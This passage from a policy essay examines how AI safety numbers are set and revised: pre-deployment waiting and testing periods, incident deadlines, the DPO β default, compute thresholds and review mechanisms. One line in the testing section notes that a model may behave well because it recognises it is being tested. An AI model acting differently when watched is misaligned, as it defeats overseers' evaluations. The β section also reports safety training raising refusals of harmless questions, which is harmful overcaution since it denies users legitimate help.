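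Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei responds that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

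This kind of wait is easier to evaluate than a testing period because its purpose is delay, which people can at least model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers would keep using their previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) expects 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't independent.

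In an earlier essay, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". By Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait adds 126 days of delay, or 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The true figure would probably be higher, because a 60-day wait adds less delay per day than a 14-day wait. So 60 to 90 days may be a reasonable first step, but nobody seems to have worked out that range from the delay Amodei wanted.

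In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is much harsher about the 14 days and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits total only 84 days.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal from earlier in November, combines the wait with testing. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to appear, such as those involving memory or large groups of agents. The test period would begin when the developer gives an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the exact model. This requirement could matter as much as the number of days, because without it a company could keep changing the model during the test period and release a version that nobody had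 tested for long.

### How long would be long enough?

The right length for a test depends on how quickly testers are still finding serious problems. Suppose a model starts with 40 of them, and testers find half of the remaining ones every 10 days. The share left after t days is then

share left = (1/2)^(t / 10)

| Length of testing | Share left | Problems left, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 38% | 15 |
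| 30 days | 1/8 | 5 |
| 60 days | 1/64 | 0.6 |
| 90 days | 1/512 | 0.1 |

At day 30, the testers are still finding a serious problem about every three days, so that seems a poor time to stop. At day 60, they find one about every 23 days. Whether to continue then depends on how bad any remaining problem might be and on the drawbacks of delay.

In this example, the number of testers matters as much as the number of days. If a second team of the same size doubles the rate of discovery, one sixty-fourth of the problems remain undiscovered after 30 days. A rule that sets only the number of days therefore lets a company comply with very little testing. Access matters too, since evaluators who can see a model's reasoning or the company's internal logs may find in a day what others would miss in a month.

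Real testing probably doesn't follow this curve, because some problems are much harder to find than others. Suppose 32 of the 40 are easy, and testers find half of the remaining easy ones every 5 days but need 60 days to find half of the 8 hard ones. After 10 days about 15 problems remain, fewer than the 20 in the first example. But after 60 days there are still 4, all of them hard, compared with less than one in the first example. A company that judged by its first 10 days would stop far too early. The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*, a short summary of the Financial Times report, mentions that some threats in GPT-4 took two months to find, which would fit the second example better.

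Testers also can't assume that the number of problems will only fall, because further training and fixes can add new ones. If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, a longer test of the same kind may find nothing more.

No AI company seems to publish the dates on which its testers found each serious problem. Without those dates, an outsider can't tell whether testers were still finding problems every few days when the company released a model or had nearly stopped finding them.

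### Where 15 days and 72 hours came from

The deadlines for reporting incidents have a clearer history. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours.

New York's 72-hour deadline almost certainly came from California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. Under the original RAISE Act, the 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred, and SB 1047 had nearly identical wording. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure had already paired a 72-hour deadline with a test of reasonable belief. The EU's 2016 data protection regulation also gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, although the European Commission first proposed 24. When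 New York's legislators later rewrote much of the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, they kept the 72-hour deadline.

California's 15 days are harder to trace. The EU's AI Act has the same general deadline for serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and shorter deadlines of 10 days for deaths and 2 days for some of the most disruptive events. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation also has deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days, so the AI Act's drafters very likely borrowed them from there. California's drafters may have done the same, but there is no direct evidence of it.

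A deadline for reporting stolen personal data doesn't necessarily suit AI incidents. Three days is long enough for a first warning but may be too short to work out why a model misbehaved. Fifteen days is slow for warning other possible victims, since the July intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than a week. A short deadline for the warning and a longer one for the explanation would serve both purposes.

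### The 90-day rule for software flaws

Computer security researchers have more experience with deadlines set at a round number of days. When they find a flaw in another company's software, they usually tell the company privately and publish the details later, so that it has time to fix the flaw but can't ignore it. In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, and gave companies 90 days to fix them before publishing the details.

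Several other periods were in use. Since 2000, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had allowed 45 days. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers, allowed 120, and Google researchers had suggested 60 for critical flaws in 2010. In 2015 Google defended 90 days as a middle-of-the-road choice, which is a fair argument for a period between 45 and 120 days but not for 90 specifically.

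The 90-day rule caused a dispute in January 2015, when Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix. Google responded the next month by allowing up to 14 extra days when a fix was nearly ready, and by moving deadlines that fell on weekends or holidays. In 2021 it began to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing details, so that users had time to install it. Flaws that attackers were already exploiting had a deadline of seven days. Other organizations, including Facebook and GitHub's security researchers, adopted 90 days, but CERT/CC kept 45. OpenAI's 2025 policy for flaws it finds in other companies' software sets no deadline by default.

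When Google's Project Zero revised its policy again in July 2025, it kept its periods of 90 and 30 days, although it had once hoped to shorten both gradually. In 2021 it wrote that it would probably move to 84 and 28 days in 2022, partly because multiples of seven would keep most deadlines off weekends. Its data supported shorter periods, since companies had fixed 85% of its first 154 resolved flaws within 90 days and were meeting the deadline about 98% of the time by 2020.

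That is some evidence of hardening, but the original reason for the deadline still applies, since companies need both time and pressure to fix flaws. Project Zero also changed the rules around the number whenever they caused trouble. A gain of six days may not have been worth asking every software company to adjust.

### Release schedules still set most testing periods

AI testing periods have not become fixed in this way. OpenAI cut its testing time from months to days within about two years. The White House cut its proposed access period from 90 days to 30 in less than two weeks, and Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending at least 60 for the industry.

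The difference probably comes from who can enforce the period. Project Zero can publish a flaw on day 90 whether or not the software company is ready. An AI company usually decides when its own testing ends, and with every extra day it loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. As with the companies' pass marks, few outsiders have had to adapt to any particular length. The greater danger for testing so far is that competition shortens it before anyone has shown that a shorter period is enough.

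The reporting deadlines are more likely to last because they are in statutes and many companies already have staff and procedures for reporting data breaches within 72 hours. If California shortened its deadline to match New York's, developers would have only one deadline to meet, but that alone wouldn't show that 72 hours is the right deadline for AI.

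## Do default settings in safety training persist in the same way?

An engineer can change a training setting by editing one line. Yet a β of 0.1, one of the best-known settings, has been a common default since 2023, even though it had received little tuning when it was introduced.

A default setting is the value a program uses unless somebody changes it. The setting β affects how strongly safety training changes a model, and somebody had to pick its value, often without much evidence. It isn't a threshold in the strict sense, though, because no duty begins at a particular value.

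### What β does

In preference training, people or another AI model compare pairs of answers to the same question and mark the better one. In the older version, the developer uses these judgements to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. If the judges preferred answers that refused to explain how to make a weapon, the reward model gives such refusals higher scores.

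The developer also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without a penalty the main model may end up giving a few high-scoring answers over and over. Training therefore tries to maximise

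expected reward − β × KL(model, reference)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero if they haven't moved. β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a dangerous question. The reference model gives the harmful answer 20% of the time and the safe one 80%. The harmful answer has a reward of 0 and the safe one a reward of 1. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e^0 = 0.2 for the harmful answer and 0.8 × e^1 = 2.17 for the safe one. The harmful answer's probability therefore falls to 0.2 / 2.37, or 8.4%.

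Theaim of the penalty is to limit drift from the original model, so the rate of harmful answers doesn't fall to zero. Leaving the model alone gives an objective of 0.80. Removing the harmful answer completely raises the expected reward to 1, but the drift penalty of 0.22 reduces the objective to 0.78. The objective is highest, at about 0.86, when the model gives the harmful answer 8.4% of the time.

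A smaller β makes drift cheaper. The harmful answer ends up at 3.3% with β = 0.5 and at 0.001% with β = 0.1.

### Why a smaller β isn't simply safer

If the reward is right, these figures seem to favour the smallest possible β. But suppose the reward model mistakenly scores the harmful answer 1 higher than the safe one, perhaps because it sounds more helpful. The same formula then gives very different results.

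| β | Harmful answer if the reward is right | Harmful answer if the reward is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 99.98% |

In the preference model that Rafailov and colleagues use, a reward gap of 1 between two answers means that judges would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, training turns this moderate preference into near-certainty, whether or not the judges were right.

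*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty, β, shrinks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports something similar in practice. Overall performance dropped sharply at smaller values of β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one, which presumably made fewer mistakes.

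One test in that study gave the opposite result, with the best score at the lowest β. GPT-4 judged that test, and the reward models had also been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the test tended to favor the same responses as the reward models. A developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that a very weak penalty was best.

The right β therefore depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. It also depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value that works well in one project may be a poor choice in another.

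### Where 0.2 and 0.1 came from

One of the oldest of these numbers comes from Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general trial-and-error training method that developers later used for preference training. PPO limits how much the model changes in a single update. Once an update has made an action more than 20% more or less likely, PPO removes the incentive to change it further in that direction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduces the 20% clipping value with the words "say, ε = 0.2".

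There was some evidence for the clipping range of 0.2, so it was less arbitrary than the casual wording suggests. *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* (2020) adopts 0.2 based on earlier comparisons in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and adds that performance doesn't depend much on the exact value. That evidence came from simulated bodies learning to move, not from language models. *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) describes the value as "usually around 0.2".

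OpenAI chose β more carefully for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) shows how human ratings changed with the strength of the penalty. Values of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. These values don't carry over directly to other methods, because the rewards may be on different scales.

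The β of 0.1 comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs of answers, while β keeps its role. The researchers used 0.1 unless they noted otherwise, and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. In an experiment on film reviews, they tried values from 0.05 to 5. But for summarization, they wrote that they "did not meaningfully tune" β and so might be underestimating DPO's performance.

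That was a reasonable choice for their purpose, which was to show that DPO worked with almost no tuning. A long search for the best β would have weakened the demonstration. They weren't trying to find the best value for other people's safety training, and their largest models had only 6 billion parameters.

### Which defaults survived

Many developers don't write their own DPO code but use TRL, a free library of training programs from the company Hugging Face. *DPO Trainer*, TRL's documentation for the method, still listed a default β of 0.1 in August 2026, so the value has probably lasted into late 2026. The default learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, is also the same as in the 2023 paper, at one millionth. However, TRL's developers use a different algorithm for making the adjustments and dropped the paper's gradual warm-up.

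The default of 0.1 has also spread to EasyDeL, another library, whose developers explain it differently. They write that higher values make training focus more on matching preferences. Hugging Face describes higher values as keeping the model closer to the reference model, which is almost the reverse.

TRL has also changed a default. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek, compares several answers to the same question and rewards the better ones. Developers often use it for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. TRL's default β for GRPO was apparently once 0.04, judging from a user's forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. It is now 0, so by default TRL applies no penalty for drift.

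Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains the change by citing several studies that found the penalty wasn't essential, after which leaving it out became common practice. A β of zero also saves memory, because the program no longer has to load the reference model. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the new default was in place by version 0.22.1, before TRL reached version 1.0 in March 2026. Unsloth builds on TRL, and its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* also lists zero. But EasyDeL's code has a default of 0.04, so the change in TRL didn't change the default for everybody.

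PPO's clipping value of 0.2 is still the default in TRL's GRPO program, but it has no effect unless the user changes other settings. By default, the program updates the model once for each batch of answers and then generates new ones, so the model never moves far enough from the version that wrote the answers for clipping to matter. A default like this can last indefinitely because nobody has a reason to remove it.

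Developers who rely on clipping often choose values other than the default of 0.2. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which collects settings from published research, lists a clipping value of 10 for DeepSeek's R1 model, fifty times the default. DAPO, a training method, kept 0.2 as its lower limit but raised the upper one to 0.28.

### What happens to safety when β changes

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether a higher or lower β is safer. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used DPO with three values of β and counted confident hallucinations (false answers given with high confidence) across 22,267 questions. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 raised the count from 1,595 (7.2%) to 1,701 (7.6%). This fits the theory that a weaker penalty amplifies errors, but the effect is small for a fourfold change in β.

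Extreme values do more damage. *Suan* (2026), which proposes an alternative to DPO, reports that the quality of DPO's answers collapsed at β = 0.01. This also made the main safety measure useless. Researchers usually count how many attacks get a harmful answer out of the model, and a model that can no longer write sensibly could look safe on that count because it gives few usable answers of any kind.

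The results in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) conflict with the worked example. The paper used DPO to train a small add-on that makes an existing model safer. About 24% of outputs were toxic at β = 0.1 and about 12% at β = 0.3, with little further improvement at β = 0.7. The text also became less fluent as β rose.

One possible explanation is that the formula describes the result of perfect training, while real training stops earlier. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, β also scales the size of each correction in DPO. A higher β could change the add-on more in the time available, even though it would keep the model closer to the reference in the long run. If so, EasyDeL's description of β may be right in some projects and Hugging Face's in others, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether 0.1 is a cautious setting.

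The training data can matter more than the exact β. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that DPO training with β at 0.1 raised the share of safe responses on a set of real chatbot conversations from 86% to 94%. But the model also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous, and its accuracy on those fell from 92% to 81%. When the researchers selected the training pairs in a more standard way, safety reached 100%, but accuracy on the harmless questions fell as low as 52%. β was presumably the same in both cases, so the choice of pairs alone lowered that accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

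Training with a standard β can also fail to make a model any safer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes safety training for a small Brazilian Portuguese model. In one attempt, the developers used DPO with β = 0.1 to train the model to prefer good refusals over harmful answers it had given. The training statistics were nearly perfect in the second round, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it hadn't seen in training.

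This can happen because DPO's usual accuracy figure counts a pair as correct if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other one. Suppose a refusal starts out a million times less likely than the harmful answer, and training raises its relative probability a thousandfold. The pair counts as correct, but the model still gives the harmful answer about 999 times in 1,000. The experiment shows that someone who keeps the default β and checks only the training statistics may not notice a failure. It doesn't show that another β would have helped, and the developers eventually changed the model's behaviour by training it directly on examples of good answers.

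### What it costs to look for a better value

The best β varies so much that developers have reason to search for it, but the search can take many training runs. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tested seven values of β, from 0.005 to 1, then tried four learning rates with each of the two best settings. That makes 15 training runs for one method on one model, compared with a single run for someone who accepts the defaults. Testing each result for safety would add to the work.

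Developers may also have to tune settings other than β. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) describes preference training as extremely sensitive to the learning rate. Someone who carefully tunes β but keeps an unsuitable learning rate may still get a poor model and blame β.

Testing several settings can improve results. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes training a model to recognize harmful requests. The researchers tested β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 at two learning rates on four versions of their method. A β of 0.3 with the higher learning rate worked best for every version. They were aiming for accurate classification, though, so 0.3 isn't necessarily better for a chatbot.

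Even researchers who search for the best setting often inherit the range of values they test. *Pre-DPO* set its range with reference to earlier work. That range includes 0.1, as do the ones in *Patching LLM Like Software* and in *Antislop* (2025), which is about removing overused phrases from a model's writing. Including the usual value is sensible because it makes results easier to compare with earlier ones, but it may also keep attention on the values around 0.1, much as an existing limit can anchor the people who review it.

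Some researchers have tried to adjust β automatically during training. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) reviews several such methods. One of them, β-DPO, sets β according to the quality of the training pairs and filters out unusual pairs using a new setting, ρ. Another adjusts β for each example within a range that depends on a setting, ε. Both methods reduce tuning, but researchers still have to choose ρ or ε.

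A better fixed default might be an easier solution than tuning the settings for each task. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested this for reinforcement learning outside language models. Tuning an algorithm for a new task took 25 to 50 trials. Using values near the middle of the settings that had worked well on other tasks recovered roughly half of the improvement from full tuning, without any trials on the new task. Nobody seems to have done anything on this scale for the safety training of language models.

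There also seems to be no survey of how often language-model researchers tune β rather than keep the default. There is even less evidence for the most capable models, because leading companies rarely publish their settings. DeepSeek is a partial exception, since it gave a β of 0.001 for R1. The experiments above mostly used small models that anyone can download. A company that spends many millions of dollars on a model can easily afford 15 trial runs on a smaller version, so it has probably tuned its settings, but outsiders can't check this.

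### Compared with a number in law

The DPO default for β meets most of the four-part test for hardening. Other values were equally defensible in 2023, and Rafailov and colleagues used one themselves. They left β untuned to show that a new method worked without much effort. That reason no longer applied once the method was well established, but the default has stayed the same.

Changing the default has become harder for Hugging Face, though a developer training one model can still replace 0.1 with 0.3 in a few seconds, as in 2023. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) reports that the library is downloaded 3 million times a month and that other projects, with thousands of users of their own, build directly on it. If TRL's developers change a default, the change immediately becomes "someone else's incident". This is a mild case of increasing returns, since each new project that depends on the default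 gives TRL's developers another reason to leave it alone. They have also put DPO in the part of the library that they promise to keep stable.

Even so, a developer who dislikes the default of 0.1 can ignore it, whereas a company can't simply ignore a legal threshold. The number persists mainly among people who haven't looked into it or lack the resources to, or who want results comparable with earlier ones. It also lasts only as long as people use the method. According to Hugging Face, the field has already shifted its attention from PPO to DPO and then to methods like GRPO, so 0.1 may become irrelevant before anyone replaces it with a different value.

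The default that changed was the one where the evidence pointed in one direction and users benefited immediately, as with the older numbers in other fields. For DPO, the best value has been higher than 0.1 in some projects and lower in others, so 0.1 has no obvious replacement.

Because defaults are easy to revise, they can change without users noticing, which is less likely with legal thresholds. A new law usually comes with a debate and a starting date, but a new default can arrive with a software update. Suppose a developer was using GRPO with a learned safety reward and had never set β. Before TRL's change, the program penalised the model for drifting. After the update it no longer did, even though the developer's own code was the same. The studies Hugging Face cites for the change are about teaching models to reason, often on problems with checkable answers. A learned safety reward is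 easier to exploit, so the penalty may still be worth having there.

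## How can a threshold be kept open to revision?

A training default can change in a routine software update that few users notice, while California has to pass a new law to change its 10^26 threshold. A safety threshold needs a process between these two, so that officials can change it when the evidence changes, but publicly and with some notice. They first have to know whether to raise or lower it, which isn't obvious for a compute threshold.

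### Should the line rise or fall?

As with the European threshold, whether the American threshold of October 2023 should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It should fall if it was meant to cover every model above some fixed level of ability, and rise if it was meant to cover only the largest training runs.

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year. After three years, the two purposes give very different thresholds:

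fixed ability: 10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^24

largest runs: 10^26 × 4.5^3 ≈ 9 × 10^27

The second figure is about 2,500 times the first. The midpoint between them, in powers of ten, is about 2 × 10^26, so a committee that compromised there would hardly change the threshold. A threshold with no stated purpose could easily remain in place for this reason, even if everyone on the committee thought it was wrong.

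Current estimates of growth in the largest runs are a little higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, puts it at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. That range would put the line between 6 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^28 after three years.

A law that relied on this range would have failed, even though the range looks narrow. The largest known run as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A threshold that rose fivefold a year from 10^26 would now be 25 times higher than that and cover no known model, partly because the original threshold was already above every model of its time.

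The largest training runs have also grown unevenly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI broke that pattern. Growth may slow again, because longer training runs have supplied about a third of it since 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. Companies may also have done larger runs that they haven't disclosed. A legislature that wants its threshold to follow the largest runs should therefore probably tie it to the runs companies report rather than to a forecast.

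### How fast does the same ability get cheaper?

The rate at which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls is much less certain. The simplest way to estimate it is to track the least compute any model has used to reach that ability by each date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how this can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If that pace continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

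More careful estimates still differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a gain of about threefold a year, but bases it on the price of running models rather than the cost of training them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models, using a method it calls "quite unreliable", and finds gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, has the highest central estimate. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The rule of thumb that Reason Foundation cites, a doubling every 16 months, is only about 1.7-fold a year.

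| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where 10^26 should be after three years |
|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Reason Foundation) | 2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 4 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 1 × 10^23 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 5 × 10^20 |

A single A100 chip could perform 5 × 10^20 operations in less than three weeks at full speed. Nobody is known to have matched a leading model of 2023 by training one from scratch with so little compute, so the 60-fold rate can't be a safe basis for a legal threshold, even if it is accurate for the models it was measured on.

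Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. Epoch AI's essay suggests that much of the gain may come from better training data, including text written by stronger models, rather than from better algorithms. The gain also seems to depend on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured improvement to two changes. The larger one is the switch to the transformer, the design that modern language models use, and it helps more as compute increases. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The models tested were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them across several powers of ten. Still, if the extrapolation holds, a rate measured on small models may be badly wrong for large ones.

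Writing any yearly rate into a law therefore seems unwise. An observed case is better evidence. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can do what the threshold was supposed to catch, the threshold is too high, regardless of how quickly that happened.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Epoch AI argues, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, that developers no longer spend their compute in the same way. If so, lowering the threshold may not be enough. When legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90–99% of training compute, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. Several other uses of compute now matter too.

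The most important factor is post-training, the later stages that refine a model, especially training it to reason through problems. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra reasoning training, which likely took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. At its highest setting, which also gave it more time to reason, o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Using the same extra compute to continue GPT-4o's pre-training would have changed its score very little. A compute total that weights every operation equally doesn't reflect this difference between post-training and pre-training.

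Distillation is harder to handle. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" to imitate it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Suppose a teacher takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train and its student takes 6 × 10^24. If the law counts only the student's training, the student is under both the American and European thresholds. If the law adds the teacher's compute, every student of that teacher is over both, even one small enough to run on a phone. Neither way of counting reliably separates dangerous students from harmless ones.

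Developers also use models to write training data. In an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, generating this data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The AI Act counts such compute but the 2023 US executive order did not, so the same model could have had a different total under each. According to Epoch AI, neither framework counts the compute spent on reward models.

After training, a model can do more if it has longer to think, or has tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. This takes computation during use, which training compute totals don't include. A model that was safely below a capability threshold at its release may cross it a year later because somebody has built better tools around it. A duty to retest old models might detect this change, but lowering the compute threshold wouldn't.

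Epoch AI doesn't conclude that governments should stop counting compute, and its practical reasons are much the same as Heim and Koessler's. But reviewers probably can't keep up if they can change only the number. They also need the power to change the counting method, which was the part of the American computer export limits that took longest to replace.

### What happens if nobody acts?

Legislators have several ways to keep a threshold open to revision. They differ mainly in what happens when the people in charge do nothing, which is often the easiest choice.

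| Mechanism | If nobody acts |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | The rule lapses, or a replacement fixed in advance takes over |
| Scheduled review | The number stays, though somebody may be able to sue |
| Indexation | A formula moves the number |
| Delegated power | The number stays |
| Trigger tied to an event | The number stays until the event happens |
| Line relative to the largest models | The number moves when the models do |
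| Revenue or spending test | The dollar figure stays, but more companies grow past it |

Expiry dates have a poor record, though they look like the most forceful way to keep a threshold open to revision. In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on new ammunition magazines that held more than ten rounds. Congress didn't renew the ban, so the limit expired in 2004 without anybody having to decide whether ten was the right number.

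Officials can also get around an expiry date. The law behind American export controls lapsed in 1994, but presidents kept the controls in force with emergency powers. Except when the law was briefly revived in 2000–2001, they relied on those powers until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018.

A rule can instead set a different number to take effect when the first one expires. In 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American derivatives markets, required firms to register as dealers if they dealt in more than $8 billion of swaps a year. The threshold was due to fall to $3 billion at the end of 2017 unless the commission decided otherwise. The commission postponed the change twice and in 2018 made $8 billion permanent, partly because its data showed that the lower threshold would cover very little extra trading. The threshold stayed the same, but the commission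 had to collect data and explain its decision, which Congress never did for the magazine limit.

### Air-quality limits and their missed deadlines

The best-documented system of scheduled reviews covers American air pollution. Since 1977 the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits for common pollutants every five years, with the first review due by the end of 1980. The agency's staff summarize the research, an independent scientific committee gives advice, and the head of the agency decides whether to change a limit. Under the law, the purpose of the limits is to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when setting them.

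The EPA often missed its deadlines. It set the limit for lead in air at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years. After an environmental group in Missouri sued, a court ordered the agency to finish a review, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit to 0.15. For ozone, the agency had nine deadlines between 1980 and 2020 but completed only five reviews.

A schedule for reviewing a threshold can even become a reason to delay changing it. In 2011 President Obama told the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, partly because the agency was due to reconsider the existing limit in 2013. The EPA finished that review in 2015.

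Even so, the results are better than those of most other mechanisms. From 1980 to 2020, every change to the main ozone limit made it stricter, while the changes to export limits and bank supervision relaxed the rules. Much of the difference is probably because the law defined the limit's purpose, kept costs out of the decision, and let outsiders sue over a missed deadline. People who would benefit from cleaner air may not have much of a lobby, but because outsiders could sue, they only needed one group willing to go to court.

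The five-year interval would be far too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years. California's yearly review is closer to the right pace, but it can only result in advice to the legislature.

### Merger thresholds that adjust themselves

Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government first. The 1976 law that requires this generally applied to deals above $15 million, and Congress did not change that figure for more than two decades, while prices and company values rose. After Congress raised it to $50 million, the number of reported deals fell from 4,926 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,187 two years later, although a slump in mergers also contributed.

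Congress also required the government to adjust the new figure every year from 2005 in line with the size of the economy. When the economy shrank after the financial crisis, the formula lowered the threshold from $65.2 million to $63.4 million without a vote or a campaign. By 2025 the threshold had risen to $126.4 million.

Indexation doesn't make the first number any less arbitrary. If $50 million was a poor choice in 2001, the equivalent figure is a poor choice today. The formula works fairly well because it has a clear, measurable purpose, which is to keep the threshold at the same size relative to the economy as in 2001. It also uses statistics from officials with no stake in any merger.

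Compute has no such index. The two purposes call for opposite formulas, estimates of the rates vary enormously, and the companies that know how much compute they used have a stake in the result.

California's vetoed SB 1047 contained something close to an index. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers would have applied its $100 million cost test using average cloud prices when training began. At late-2023 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $140–280 million, well over the limit. But Epoch AI's dashboard shows that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If cloud prices followed, the same run would cost only $42–85 million three years later, and a developer could use about 1.2–2.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The compute figure in the bill would have stayed the same while the effective threshold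 rose, which is the wrong direction for catching a fixed level of ability.

### Delegated powers and triggers

If a legislature lets an official change the number, the official can act faster than the legislature could, but may never act at all. The European Commission has had this power over the EU threshold since 2024 and doesn't appear to have used it. *SB 1047* would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The bill was vetoed, so nobody knows how well this would have worked, but an annual deadline would at least have made any delay visible.

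A law can also require a review after an event such as an accident or the discovery that a model below the threshold has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations would have been a good trigger. A simpler trigger is the number of models above the threshold. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. At that rate, a review triggered by the fiftieth model would begin in late 2027. But this trigger would track how many companies are training large models, which may have little to do with how dangerous the models are.

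Officials may also abandon a trigger when it is close to being met. In December 2012 the Federal Reserve said it expected to keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided inflation stayed under control. By early 2014 unemployment had fallen to 6.7% sooner than expected, and the Fed dropped the figure because it didn't think the economy was ready for higher rates. This may well have been the right decision, but it suggests that a numerical trigger constrains officials least when it is about to be met.

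### A cap that could change every quarter

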